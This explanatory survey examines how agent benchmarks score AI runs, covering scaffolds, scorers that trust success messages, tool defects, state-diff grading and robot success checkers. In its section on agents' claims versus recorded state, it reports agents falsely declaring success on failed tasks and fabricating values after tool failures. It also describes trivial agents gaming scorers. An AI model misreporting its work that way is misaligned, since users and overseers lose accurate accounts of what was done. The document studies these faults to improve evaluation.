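Zhang and colleagues also state the problem as an argument about what a score can reveal. They write the score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the scorer. A leaderboard keeps c and j fixed, varies m, and invites readers to treat the result as a property of m. The argument against this reading has two premises:

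1. The scaffold makes every decision that matters to the work, so the model only fills in a template.
2. The scorer grades only the form of the submission and the agent's report about it.

Two models that fill in the template equivalently therefore get the same score, and no calculation from the leaderboard scores can show any difference between them.

The first premise is enough for this conclusion if the template leads to identical submissions, as the experiment with F1 showed. Removing the scaffold is not enough because, by the second premise, the scorer may misjudge the differences that then become visible.

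However, the first premise does not hold for the whole published benchmark. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 averaged 97.5 points over the ten tasks, GPT-5 93.2 and Llama 89.3. The systems scored nearly the same on nine tasks but differed by up to 79 points on the other, where the service became harder to use as the agent progressed. The models evidently still had some influence on that task. Zhang and colleagues attribute an earlier 21-point gap on it to the scaffold, the use of a single seed and a slow model reaching the step limit.

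If the model makes every decision that matters and the score always rises with the true quality of the submission, a difference in score between two models on the same seed reflects a difference in what they did. It may not reflect a stable difference in ability, because a model can act differently on two attempts at the same task. GPT-5 and Claude-Fable-5 ran with their providers' default randomness because the interfaces did not let the experimenters set it to zero.

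By the same argument, other benchmarks must let the model make the decisions they claim to measure. If the scaffold makes those decisions instead, the developer can either return them to the model or describe the score as the performance of the model and scaffold together. The second option is reasonable for a company that intends to deploy both together.

A decision left to the model also can't distinguish models if they all make it the same way. In an intermediate version of ComtradeBench, the model's only important choice was whether to retry or skip a page after an error, and in 120 runs no model skipped.

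### What the repaired benchmark measures

A larger test with the slim scaffold and F1 covered eight models on five tasks, with ten seeds for each. Claude-Fable-5 averaged 0.974, GPT-5 0.930, Claude-Haiku-4.5 0.924 and GPT-4o 0.805, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0 throughout. GPT-5 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 had almost the same average, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 while Claude-Haiku-4.5's scored 0.787. Someone who needs a usable result every time might choose Claude-Haiku-4.5, even though it is the smaller model.

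These figures depend on whether the model submits its records as well as on its decisions about faults. The slim scaffold requires the model to write out every cleaned record in a single final call. With the intermediate scaffold, which wrote the file itself, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. With the slim one, it fetched rows but submitted an empty file. Its score of 0 therefore reflects a failure to submit the data and gives little information about how well it would clean them.

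The problem was much worse on a task with 750 records. Each record takes about 54 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes), and the models could write at most 6,000 or 12,000 tokens. Even at the higher limit, a perfect agent could submit only about 30% of the records, for an F1 of about 0.46. The best average F1 was 0.127. Zhang and colleagues excluded this task from the main results because the output limit would have determined the score.

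The original scorer also affected a research finding. The team preregistered the hypothesis that steadily increasing faults harm agents more than constant faults of the same average intensity. The first run departed from the preregistered plan and found no effect. A second run followed the plan, and under the original scorer GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower with increasing faults (p = 0.034), which met the plan's criterion for confirming the hypothesis. Under F1, the difference was practically zero, as the agent had submitted equally correct data in both conditions.

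Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect existed only in features such as logging. It could also be due to chance, since only one of the three models they tested showed it, at a modest level of significance. Either way, the result is not evidence that increasing faults made the data worse.

They also found signs of a scaffold effect in τ-bench, which comes with four scaffolds. GPT-4o's average on 15 retail tasks ranged from 0.400 with one scaffold to 0.667 with another, and the ranking of the three models they tested also changed. But rerunning one combination of model and scaffold unchanged moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, so part of the variation is noise. The four scaffolds also differ in how they treat malformed calls, so comparing them is a less controlled test than moving specific decisions from the program to the model.

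### Counting tool calls

A benchmark may count an agent's calls to judge whether it did the work, as in the earlier cancellation example, or whether it did so efficiently. The second use seems safer because the scorer can first check that the agent succeeded. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a count agrees with human judgement.

RideWay has 58 tasks in which an agent books rides for a simulated customer, in Chinese. Three language models decide whether each run succeeded. Successful runs then lose points for tool calls and messages beyond the numbers that human annotators needed for the same task:

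U = success × 0.8838^(extra calls) × 0.7829^(extra messages)

A successful run with no extras scores 1. Three extra calls lower the score to about 0.69, and three extra messages lower it to about 0.48. Han and colleagues derived the two factors from human annotators' choices between pairs of successful runs, so the formula reflects how much the annotators minded extra calls and extra messages.

They then tried the formula on 75 pairs from other tasks. When the runs differed in the number of messages, it agreed with the human choice in 90.6% of 53 pairs. When only the number of tool calls differed, it agreed in 50% of 22 pairs, which is no better than chance. The formula always picks the run with fewer calls, but the annotators had preferred the run with more calls in 11 of those 22 pairs.

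A call count does not distinguish useful extra calls from wasted ones. An agent that compares travel times to several pickup points makes extra calls but may save the customer from a bad booking. In one run, an agent searched for five wrong places before using the destination the customer had given it.

To test whether the even split came from annotators choosing at random, a second person judged 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls, and agreed with the original choice in 78.3% of them. The formula agreed with one person in only 52.2% of the pairs and with the other in 60.9%. People could therefore see a difference between the runs that the number of calls did not capture. The samples are small, most of the labels came from one annotator, and preferences about ride bookings may not carry over to other work. But the underlying problem is general, because a count of calls leaves out what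 each call was for.

### When the answer is itself a number

When the user asks for a count, comparing numbers is the right check. *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) describes 886 tasks based on documents, photographs and videos from factories, warehouses and shops. An agent might look for workers without protective equipment or estimate how long a job took. Its evaluation gives a language model the question, the correct answer and the agent's answer. The model judges whether the content is correct or partly correct, and a numerical score measures how close any figures are.

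For counts, the numerical score is 1 if the number is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The reference number comes from human annotators, which avoids ComtradeBench's main mistake, but a matching number doesn't show whether the agent counted the right things. Suppose three workers in a photograph have no helmet. An agent that misses one of them and wrongly includes someone else will also answer "three". If the user only wants the total, that answer is correct, though by luck. If a supervisor has to speak to the workers, the benchmark should require the agent to give their positions and check those against the correct ones.

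A written description also cannot establish what a scoring program does. Takahashi and colleagues' printed formula for time divides the agent's error by a threshold but does not subtract the result from 1. As printed, it gives an exact answer 0 and a worse answer a higher score. Their formula for distance gives better answers higher scores, so the time formula is probably a misprint. Running the program on a few answers of known quality would show whether it contains the same error.

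### How common format-based scorers are

ComtradeBench might be an unusual case. To find out, Zhang and colleagues classified the main scorers of nine benchmarks:

| Main kind of scorer | What it checks | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Format or self-report | The form of the submission and the agent's account of it | ComtradeBench |
| Outcome | The final answer or state, against a correct one | τ-bench, GAIA, SWE-bench, WebArena, AgentBench, OSWorld |
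| Specification | A tool call, against the required function and arguments | BFCL |
| Model judge | Whether a language model accepts the result | ToolBench |

Only one of the nine scorers relied purely on format or self-report, and it was the researchers' own. They ran four of the scorers on prepared submissions: those of ComtradeBench, τ-bench, BFCL (the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard) and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. GAIA's scorer accepted five correct answers and five harmless variations in format, and rejected five invented answers. BFCL's scorer returned the expected result in all 2,000 tests, although it checks only whether a call is written correctly and does not run it. The researchers classified the other five benchmarks by reading the source code.

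This is good evidence against the idea that most well-known agent benchmarks only count rows or check formats. It is weaker evidence of how often the fault occurs in general. ComtradeBench is in the sample because its developers already knew about the problem. Excluding it leaves eight benchmarks, none of which has the fault. Even if those eight were a random sample, the overall rate could still be fairly high. If 31% of all benchmarks had the fault, the chance of finding none in eight would be 0.69⁸, or about 5%. The eight are also mostly famous benchmarks that many people have examined, so smaller and newer ones may well be worse.

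The classification also covers only the main kind of scorer in each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ask whether an invented submission can score as high as a correct one. They answer "partial" for OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and yes for ToolBench, because its model judge has no correct answer to compare with. Invented work can therefore pass scorers other than those that check only format.

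A scorer that checks outcomes can still be inaccurate. τ-bench's scorer correctly rejected a run with a corrupted database entry and another with a wrong answer, but it still passes the silent agent described earlier on some tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-bench, and reported faults such as incorrect reference answers, overly rigid comparisons of states and scoring that considers only the answer. Format-based scorers may be rare among prominent benchmarks, but the census does not estimate how often the other scorers are wrong.

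## Success messages with no change behind them

For an agent to cancel an order, four things have to happen:

1. The agent issues a call to the cancellation tool.
2. The call is well formed, with the name of an existing function and valid arguments.
3. The tool returns a success message.
4. The order's status changes in the database.

An agent can attempt a tool call without changing the database. It may misspell the function's name, or send a well-formed call for an order that has already shipped and get an error. A faulty tool may also return a success message without making the change, which is known as a phantom effect. An error message does not prove that nothing changed, because a tool can make the change and then lose the connection before it replies.

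Scorers differ in how many of these events their evidence can establish:

| What the scorer reads | Example | Last event it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | A search for "cancelled" | None |
| The text of the call | The syntax track of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | The call is well formed |
| The tool's response | CRM-Agent-Bench's check on required calls | The tool returned a success message |
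| The database after the run | τ²-bench's comparison of states | The state changed |

### Grading the call and not its execution

The syntax track of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree without running it. The tree holds the function's name and each argument with its value, so differences in spacing do not matter. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), which used BFCL to compare formats for tool calls, BFCL compares the model's call with a reference call. *APIGen* (2024), a paper on training data for tool-calling models, lists the main checks as the function's name, the required parameters and the data types.

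Suppose the reference call is `cancel_order(order_id=4417)`. A model that writes this call passes, even if the tool is broken or order 4417 does not exist.

Checking calls without executing them is a reasonable test for a developer connecting a model to their own tools, because the model only has to write correct calls and the developer handles the rest. The test needs no environment and gives the same result every time. But it can't show whether a model would notice an error and recover, because the model never receives a response. BFCL also has a track that executes the calls, and its multi-turn tasks compare the state of a simulator, so what a BFCL score means depends on the track.

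Vaghasiya and colleagues propose reporting separate results for the tool call, the task and the verified outcome. A phantom effect would then appear as a correct call with a failed outcome, a distinction that a single pass-or-fail result cannot show. In Tool-Veritas, the benchmark they built on this idea, a program checks after each turn whether the state meets the required conditions. A language model judges only qualities such as clear communication, and it cannot overturn a failed state check.

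### Turning a tool's documentation into a contract

Even a scorer that reads the database relies on the tools to write to it correctly. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether tools do this by checking their behaviour against their documentation.

A contract is a file of clauses that a program can evaluate as true or false. Some clauses state what must be true before a call, what the call should change, and what it should leave unchanged. Others state which arguments should affect the result and which response counts as success. A person or a language model writes each clause from the documentation. If a clause quotes the documentation, a program checks that the quote appears at the cited line.

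One of the tools is refuel_data, from τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its documentation states that the line's status must be "Active", and that the tool raises an error if its checks fail. The resulting clause requires an error and no change of state whenever the line is not active. The checker then tests the tool in four steps:

1. It builds a fresh environment and saves a snapshot of the state.
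2. It looks through the snapshot for arguments that break the condition, and finds a customer whose line is suspended.
3. It calls the tool to add 40 GB to that line.
4. It saves a second snapshot and compares both snapshots and the tool's response with the clause.

The tool returned "Successfully added 40.0 GB". The line's extra data had gone from 0 to 40 GB and the customer had a new draft bill for $80, so the tool had violated its contract. The program contained code for the check, but someone had commented it out.

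The checker marks each clause as conforming, violated or untestable. A person reads the source code before a violation counts as a confirmed defect. On τ²-bench, 96 of 180 clause results were untestable.

All simulated environments simplify the real world, so the audit needs a rule for telling a simplification from a defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification as harmless only if text the agent can see discloses it. When an agent cancels a flight in τ²-bench, for example, the tool does not release the seats. The developers knew this, and the program logs "Seats release not implemented!!!", but the agent never sees the log. The audit therefore lists this as a defect but leaves it out of the main findings because the expectation that seats should be released comes from the developers' notes.

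### Six classes of defect

The audit defines six classes by comparing the state before a call, the state after it, the arguments and the response. The examples are defects the audit confirmed.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool signals success, but the advertised change is absent | MedAgentBench's write requests |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool proceeds although a stated condition is false | Adding data to a suspended line in τ²-bench |
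| Ignored argument | Changing an argument that should matter makes no difference to the state | A car rental in AgentDojo that is stored without its end time |
| Partial effect | Some of the advertised changes occur and others do not | The cancelled flight whose seats stay occupied |
| Invariant break | A condition that should always hold becomes false after permitted calls | None confirmed |
| Reset leak | Resetting the environment does not restore its initial state | None confirmed |

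AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents resist malicious instructions planted in the text their tools return. Its car-rental tool drops the end time from the stored reservation but repeats it in the success message, so an agent that relies on the message has no sign that the end time wasn't saved. No AgentDojo task uses this tool, so the defect cannot have affected a score.

Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 tools that are supposed to change something: 19 from τ²-bench, seven from AgentDojo, five from MM-ToolSandbox and three from MedAgentBench. They confirmed seven tool defects and one scorer defect. Besides those in the table, AgentDojo's tool for scheduled payments can make a payment recurring but cannot undo this. It returns a message that the payment was updated in both cases. Another AgentDojo tool takes the email address for an invitation but never uses it. In MM-ToolSandbox,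 a payment tool does not apply the requested sort order.

These results do not give a defect rate for agent benchmarks. The audit included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench because the researchers already knew of defects in them. People found seven of the eight defects by reading code, and a program that scans source code for suspicious patterns found the eighth. The snapshot tests only confirmed these defects after they had been found.

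AgentDojo is the exception, because later rounds extended the audit to all 25 of its state-changing tools. At least five departed from their documentation, three crashed the checker and 17 appeared to conform. Nobody had suspected a defect in one of the five, the tool for cancelling calendar events. According to its documentation, it removes the event from the calendar, but AgentDojo's listing tools still return the event afterwards.

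### How many defects the checker misses

To find out how much the checker overlooks, Bellibatlu and colleagues introduced defects into real tools and ran the checker on them.

| Type of introduced defect | Number introduced | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | 7 | 5 |
| Unenforced precondition | 7 | 1 |
| Ignored argument | 21 | 4 |
| Partial effect | 8 | 1 |
| Invariant break | 8 | 0 |

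It detected 11 of the 51. Of the rest, 33 were clear misses, and the others ended in errors or could not be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract already had a clause that covered the defect, but no test call exposed it. Some of these altered tools may have behaved exactly like the originals, in which case there was nothing to detect. Perhaps more often, the checker did not try the right arguments. The result for phantom effects is better, but seven cases are too few for a reliable rate.

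False alarms were less of a problem. All 25 of the checker's flags on deliberately altered tools, including some in a small artificial environment, were correct. But it flagged two of five defect-free cases that the researchers had designed to look defective. In one, a call set a reservation's baggage to the number of bags it already had. The state didn't change, so the checker wrongly reported that the tool had ignored its arguments.

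The 17 AgentDojo tools that appeared to conform may therefore contain further defects. Someone verified each confirmed defect in the source code, so these findings do not rely on the checker, though they still depend on how the researchers interpreted the documentation. Two independently written sets of contracts gave the same verdict in 98 of 99 comparisons on tools the second writer had not seen. Language models from the same family wrote both sets, however, so two people might agree less often.

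### MedAgentBench's write requests

The audit's clearest case is *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a hospital's electronic health records. It has 300 tasks from two physicians and a server that holds the records of 100 patients. In the 150 query tasks, the agent only looks up information. In the 150 action tasks, it may have to record a measurement, order a test or prescribe a drug.

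In one type of action task, the agent looks up a patient's potassium level and orders a supplement if the level is below 3.5. The dose is 10 units for every 0.1 below this threshold, so a patient at 3.2 needs 30 units. The agent uses two standard web requests: a GET request to fetch the level and a POST request to submit the order, with a payload that identifies the patient, the drug and the dose.

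Only the GET request goes to the server. For the POST request, a program checks only that the payload is valid JSON and returns a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully". No order reaches the patient's record. After the run, the grader searches the transcript for requests that received this message and checks their payloads against the task's rules.

Bellibatlu and colleagues call this kind of grader an ungrounded oracle, because it uses the agent's request and a message about it to decide whether a change happened. None of the graders for the 150 action tasks reads the new record back. Sixty rely on the transcript alone. The other 90 also consult live records, presumably to work out whether an order was needed, but still take the order itself from the transcript.

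The tool's defect and the grader's defect make each other harder to notice. The score is the same whether or not the server stores anything. If the grader had checked the server for new orders, it would have failed every run that required one, and the developers would have noticed at once.

Jiang and colleagues explain that they chose this design to avoid long waits. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, and real writes would have required a fresh server for every task so that one task's orders did not affect the next. For 300 tasks in sequence, that would be seven and a half hours of waiting per model. They also state that their checks verify the payload of POST requests.

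Measuring payload correctness is legitimate. When an agent writes a prescription, it is responsible for choosing the right patient, drug and dose, and the hospital's software is responsible for storing the order. If that software works, a correct request leads to a correct record, so testing the request could be a good guide to how the agent would perform on a real system.

Bellibatlu and colleagues object to the false success message the agent receives, not to the missing write itself. Neither the instructions nor the function descriptions mention that writes have no effect. This could change the agent's behaviour in two ways. A real server would reject some malformed orders, giving the agent a chance to correct them, but here any valid JSON gets the success message. Also, a careful agent that reads the record back after placing an order would find the order missing. It might then lose the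 point by ordering the drug again or telling the user that the order had failed. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

The score's name is a separate problem. Jiang and colleagues report an "Action SR" (success rate) of between 0% and 71.33% for twelve models. They describe the action tasks as requiring "the modification of medical records", although no run modified any. Later readers may take the name literally. In its entry on the second version, *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes MedAgentBench as emphasising "agentic reasoning, planning and execution in EHRs" (electronic health records). The action score is also part of the benchmark's headline result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2's overall score of 69.67% is the average of 85.33% on queries and 54.00% on actions.

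The defence is convincing for the measurement, but it does not justify the message to the agent. Changing the message to "request recorded for grading" and the label to "correct request rate" would resolve most of the complaint and take almost no work. Neither change would show how agents cope with a server that stores or rejects their orders. *PhysicianBench* (2026), another benchmark on health records, runs each task in an isolated container with its own server, loaded with the relevant patient's record, so agents can create orders without affecting other tasks.

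### Refuelling a suspended line in τ²-bench

τ²-bench's telecom scorer does read the state. Could the defect in refuel_data still lead to a wrong score?

Bellibatlu and colleagues first identified the exposed tasks, those where the scorer reads data that the faulty tool could have altered. They found 1,135 among the 2,285 telecom tasks in the full file. A wrong verdict is possible in these tasks, but only if the agent adds data to an inactive line. The reference solutions call refuel_data in 1,120 tasks, but never on an inactive line. When the researchers replayed five of these solutions with the defective tool and a repaired one, no verdict changed.

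They then built sequences of actions that would reach the defect. In each of the 1,120 tasks, they kept the reference solution but suspended the line just before adding the data. A second version also reactivated the line afterwards. For comparison, they tested the airline defect by booking a flight and then cancelling it.

| Constructed sequence | Tasks | Passes with the defective tool | Passes with the repaired tool |
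|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the line, add data | 1,120 | 312 | 0 |
| Suspend the line, add data, reactivate the line | 1,120 | 1,120 | 0 |
| Book a flight, then cancel it | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the scorer passed every run with the defective tool and failed every run with the repaired one. The repaired tool rejects requests to add data to a suspended line, so the customer never gets the data and the scorer's check fails. That failure is reasonable, but the pass with the defective tool is doubtful because the agent billed the customer for an operation the documentation forbids.

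How serious this is depends on the purpose of the rule. After reactivation, the customer has a working line with the extra data, which is roughly what the task asked for, so someone who cares only about that result might accept the pass. But the same actions would have failed in a system that enforces its rules, so anyone who wants to know whether the agent would succeed in such a system should not accept it.

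In the first row, the line was still suspended when the runs ended, so 808 of them failed other checks regardless of the defect. In the airline runs, the extra booking made the final database differ from the expected one even after the tool was repaired, so the verdict did not change.

The 1,120 passes show that a wrong verdict is possible, but not how often one occurs. The researchers, rather than an agent, chose the actions. They built one sequence for each eligible task, so the number of eligible tasks in the file determined the total. The sequences were also very similar, because each added the same detour to the task's reference solution.

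The frequency depends on two quantities. If r is the share of real runs that reach the defect, and v is the share of those runs in which it changes the verdict, then

share of runs with a changed verdict = r × v.

The experiment gives a v of 1 for one kind of sequence and 312/1,120, or about 0.28, for another. It does not estimate r. If one run in a thousand reached the defect, the effect on a published score would be at most 0.1 percentage points. Researchers could estimate r by searching recorded agent runs for calls to refuel_data on inactive lines. The runs would need to come from the tasks people use, since the τ²-bench paper evaluates only about 114 of the 2,285 tasks.

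### Agents' claims compared with the recorded state

In a phantom effect, an honest agent passes on a false message from a tool. In other cases, the tools work properly but the agent makes a claim that their responses do not support.

Advani repeated his τ²-bench analysis of closing messages on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of an AppWorld run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, so he did not have to interpret its wording. The benchmark's tests then check the state of the apps. The agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which it filled in the field.

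That figure covers only some of the agent designs and runs. Advani left out two of the four designs because they always wrote "success", and also 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no status. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. On τ²-bench, the share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so no single rate applies to agents in general.

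The AppWorld runs also suggest that the sequence of four events tends to break when the agent never issues the necessary call. The strongest signs of a false claim were long series of calls that only read data, with no call to change anything before the agent declared success.

A false claim can lead to real changes elsewhere. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation's details, although it had not captured the page. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with flight times and the status "confirmed". A scorer that checked only the calendar would find two well-formed events, even though the booking was incomplete.

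Whether agents report a failure seems to depend heavily on what their tools return. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mostly when the tool's response did not signal the failure. For *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues had human annotators label 3,600 responses from six models after tool failures. The rate of false success reports was 22.8% by default, 9.3% when the models were instructed to be transparent, and 0.8% under the paper's "structured evidence contract".

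Better instructions are therefore effective when the agent has evidence of a failure that it can report. They would help much less with a phantom effect, where the tool returns a success message although nothing changed, because the agent could discover the problem only by reading the state again.

A scorer may not have the state either, or may not have saved it. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, examined stored records from five benchmarks to see whether they supported the published verdicts. For each case they used a checklist based on the benchmark's own definition of success, and sorted the records into three groups: the evidence supports success, contradicts it, or is insufficient to decide. If P of N records support success and U are undecided, the true success rate lies between

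P / N and (P + U) / N.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's own score | Range the evidence supports | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| tau3-retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld (personal apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| AgentDojo (security) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

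AndroidWorld's score falls within its range, but the range is so wide that the records can hardly confirm or refute the score. The range is wide mainly because the records often lack the phone's state after the run. The scorer may have read that state correctly without saving it, so the undecided half of the cases should not count as failures. The sample was also small, with 41 cases compared with 100 for each of the other benchmarks.

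The result for tau3-retail is more damaging because almost every record was decidable, yet the benchmark's score was 6 percentage points above the top of the range. Gao and Zhou found that the scorer could accept runs in which a required action had failed. AppWorld's score, by contrast, matched the evidence exactly.

These ranges are reliable only if the checklists and the stored evidence are. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the method assumes the tool that produced the evidence is reliable. If the only stored trace of a change is a tool's success message, a phantom effect could pass this audit too.

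## Checks that read the final state

A scorer that reads the environment after the run doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work or on what the tools reported. But someone still has to choose which parts of the state to check and what they should contain. Benchmarks make these choices in four main ways.

### Four designs, one calendar

Suppose a user writes, "Move Friday's budget meeting to 3 pm, invite Dana and tell me who else is coming." The agent finds a design review in the 3 pm slot and deletes it without asking. It then moves the budget meeting, invites Dana and lists the other guests. Most users would call this run a failure, because they have lost a meeting.

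The simplest check reads a single field. In this example, it would look up the budget meeting's start time and pass the run if it is 15:00. This run passes, but so would one in which the agent forgot to invite Dana.

Such a check can also fail good work if the field is no longer where the scorer looks for it. Some tasks in OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, use scorers that find a value on a website by its label or position in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. They estimate that this lowered the best open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

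A list of task-specific assertions covers more. For the calendar task, the author might require that the budget meeting starts at 3 pm and that the guest list includes Dana and all the earlier guests. This catches a forgotten invitation, but the run with the deleted review still passes because no assertion checks the review. Assertions can also be too specific. An agent might create a new 3 pm entry with the same guests and delete the old one. The user would see the same calendar, but an assertion about the original entry's identifier would fail.

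Comparing the whole database with the one produced by the author's reference run solves the problem of the deleted review. The benchmark computes a hash of each database, which is a short string that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. The run passes if the two hashes match. τ²-bench uses this kind of comparison.

A hash comparison fails a run for any difference from the reference state, even a harmless one. If the agent adds the note "moved at Sam's request", the hashes differ. If the user had asked for any free slot on Friday afternoon, several end states would be equally good, but the reference run ends in only one of them. The checklist from Zhu and colleagues therefore requires the reference to include every state that a successful run could reach.

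BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard, has a similar problem in its multi-turn tasks, which compare the state of a simulator. In 50 of these tasks, Vaghasiya and colleagues found 25 official failures, 20 of them labeled "state mismatch". That label covered both real failures, in which the agent had omitted a required action, and mismatches caused by punctuation or by fields unrelated to the request.

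### Grading the difference between two snapshots

The fourth design compares the state at the end with the state at the start. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use it for 224 tasks on working copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The scorer saves the service's tables before and after each run and sorts the differences into three groups:

- added records, which exist only in the second snapshot;
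- deleted records, which exist only in the first;
- updated records, which have the same identifier in both but different contents.

The assertions for each task describe the expected differences, for instance one updated event with a start time of 15:00. A separate list names fields that the scorer should ignore, such as the time of the last edit. Any other change counts as a side effect and fails the run. Pysklo and colleagues call this rule the closed-world invariant. The result of a run is

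pass = c × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

where each aᵢ is 1 if assertion i holds and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 only if the run made no unexplained change. For the calendar run, the scorer would find these differences:

| Change | Record and field | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | Budget meeting, start | 10:00 | 15:00 | Expected |
| Updated | Budget meeting, guests | Ali, Kim | Ali, Kim, Dana | Expected |
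| Updated | Budget meeting, last edit | Monday | Tuesday | Ignored |
| Deleted | Design review | 15:00 | none | Unexplained |

Both assertions hold, but the deleted review sets c to 0, so the run fails. The benchmark also reports a partial score based on the number of assertions that hold, and a side effect sets that to 0 too.

Under the closed-world rule, a good run fails if the author forgot to allow for a harmless change, whereas a forgotten condition in an ordinary list of assertions lets a bad run pass. Language models drafted the assertions in Agent-Diff and people reviewed the tasks, so some such omissions are likely. An agent that recreated the budget meeting as a new entry could also fail, because the scorer would find a deletion and an addition instead of the expected update.

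Pysklo and colleagues say that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent changed unrelated records. This is hard to reconcile with τ-bench's rule that the final database must be identical to the expected one, which would catch an extra deletion. A state difference still has two advantages over a hash, since it can leave out irrelevant fields and shows the developer which record is wrong.

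As with the cancelled order, checking the database can't show what the agent told the user. The four designs also miss anything the agent did and then undid. If it had deleted the design review and restored it a minute later, the two snapshots might be identical, even if the guests had received a cancellation. The calendar also wouldn't show whether the agent had asked for permission first.

### When the right outcome is no change

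Some requests in τ-bench's airline tasks are impossible and should leave the database unchanged. This is how the do-nothing agent described earlier passed 38% of those tasks, more than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues give for an agent based on GPT-4o. An active agent can score lower because it may grant impossible requests and may also fail many of the possible ones.

Zhu and colleagues present this flaw as an example of poor task validity, but in their detailed findings they list it as breaking a rule for outcome validity. The rule requires the expected state to be complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it.

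The fault lies mainly with the scorer. The tasks are useful because customers do make impossible requests, and an agent that breaks the airline's rules will alter the database and fail. But a proper refusal also includes telling the customer that the change is not possible, and the scorer doesn't check for this. If the developers added that check without changing the tasks, the silent agent would fail all of them.

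A check for refusals would still pass an agent that answers "I'm afraid that isn't possible" to every request. This weakness comes from the tasks, because on a set of impossible requests, an agent that always refuses scores the same as one that knows the rules. The developers could pair each impossible request with a similar permitted one and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An easier measure, which Zhu and colleagues include in their checklist, is to publish the scores of trivial agents alongside the others.

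### Success checkers in robot simulators

A robot simulator provides unusually complete evidence because it holds the position of every object. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the scorers of 142 tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo benchmarks. The scorer, called a success checker in this field, reads the simulator's state repeatedly during a run, and the run ends as a success the first time the checker's conditions hold.

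Developers can test a checker on a scripted expert, a program that performs the task in the intended way. But a trained robot model may stop halfway or use a different method, and so reach states on which nobody has tested the checker. Song and colleagues built a system called SimAudit to find such states. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code accepts.
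2. It compares the two descriptions and proposes up to four states in which the checker would give the wrong verdict.
3. It writes a program that brings about each state in the simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible, and runs the unmodified checker.
4. If the checker gives the predicted verdict, a separate model examines pictures of the scene from several angles. This reviewer sees the instruction and the verdict but not the code. It decides whether the verdict is wrong and whether the state could occur without artificially moving objects into place.

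One task asks the robot to place an object on a stand. The checker tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the latest command to each gripper was "open". It doesn't test the object's height or whether the object touches the stand. In SimAudit's run, the robot held a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. The checker reported success one simulation step after the open command, while the mouse was still in the gripper.

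The model proposed 568 states, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183. After the review and removing duplicates, 61 distinct defects remained, in 49 of the 142 tasks, so about 35% of the checkers had at least one confirmed defect. Of the 61 defects, 40 cause false passes, which the paper calls phantom successes, and 21 cause false failures, which it calls silent failures.

| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
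|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a defect | 25 | 13 | 11 | 49 |
| Defects causing false passes | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| Defects causing false failures | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |

RoboCasa365's checkers are mostly too lenient and RoboDojo's mostly too strict, so it would be wrong to say that simulated success rates are generally inflated. The direction depends largely on the kind of mistake in the checker:

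| Cause | Example | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A bottle counts as shaken when the robot has only lifted it | 17 | 0 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| Verdict too early | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | A digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
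| Proxy signal | The checker reads the gripper's last command and not its fingers | 10 | 6 |

The simulator stores the gripper command as part of its state, so a checker that reads the command is reading the state. But the command only records what the program requested, much like a tool call, and the fingers may not have moved yet. Zhu and colleagues found a similar mistake in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. Its scorer searched the database's log for a delay command without checking that the database had executed it, which inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

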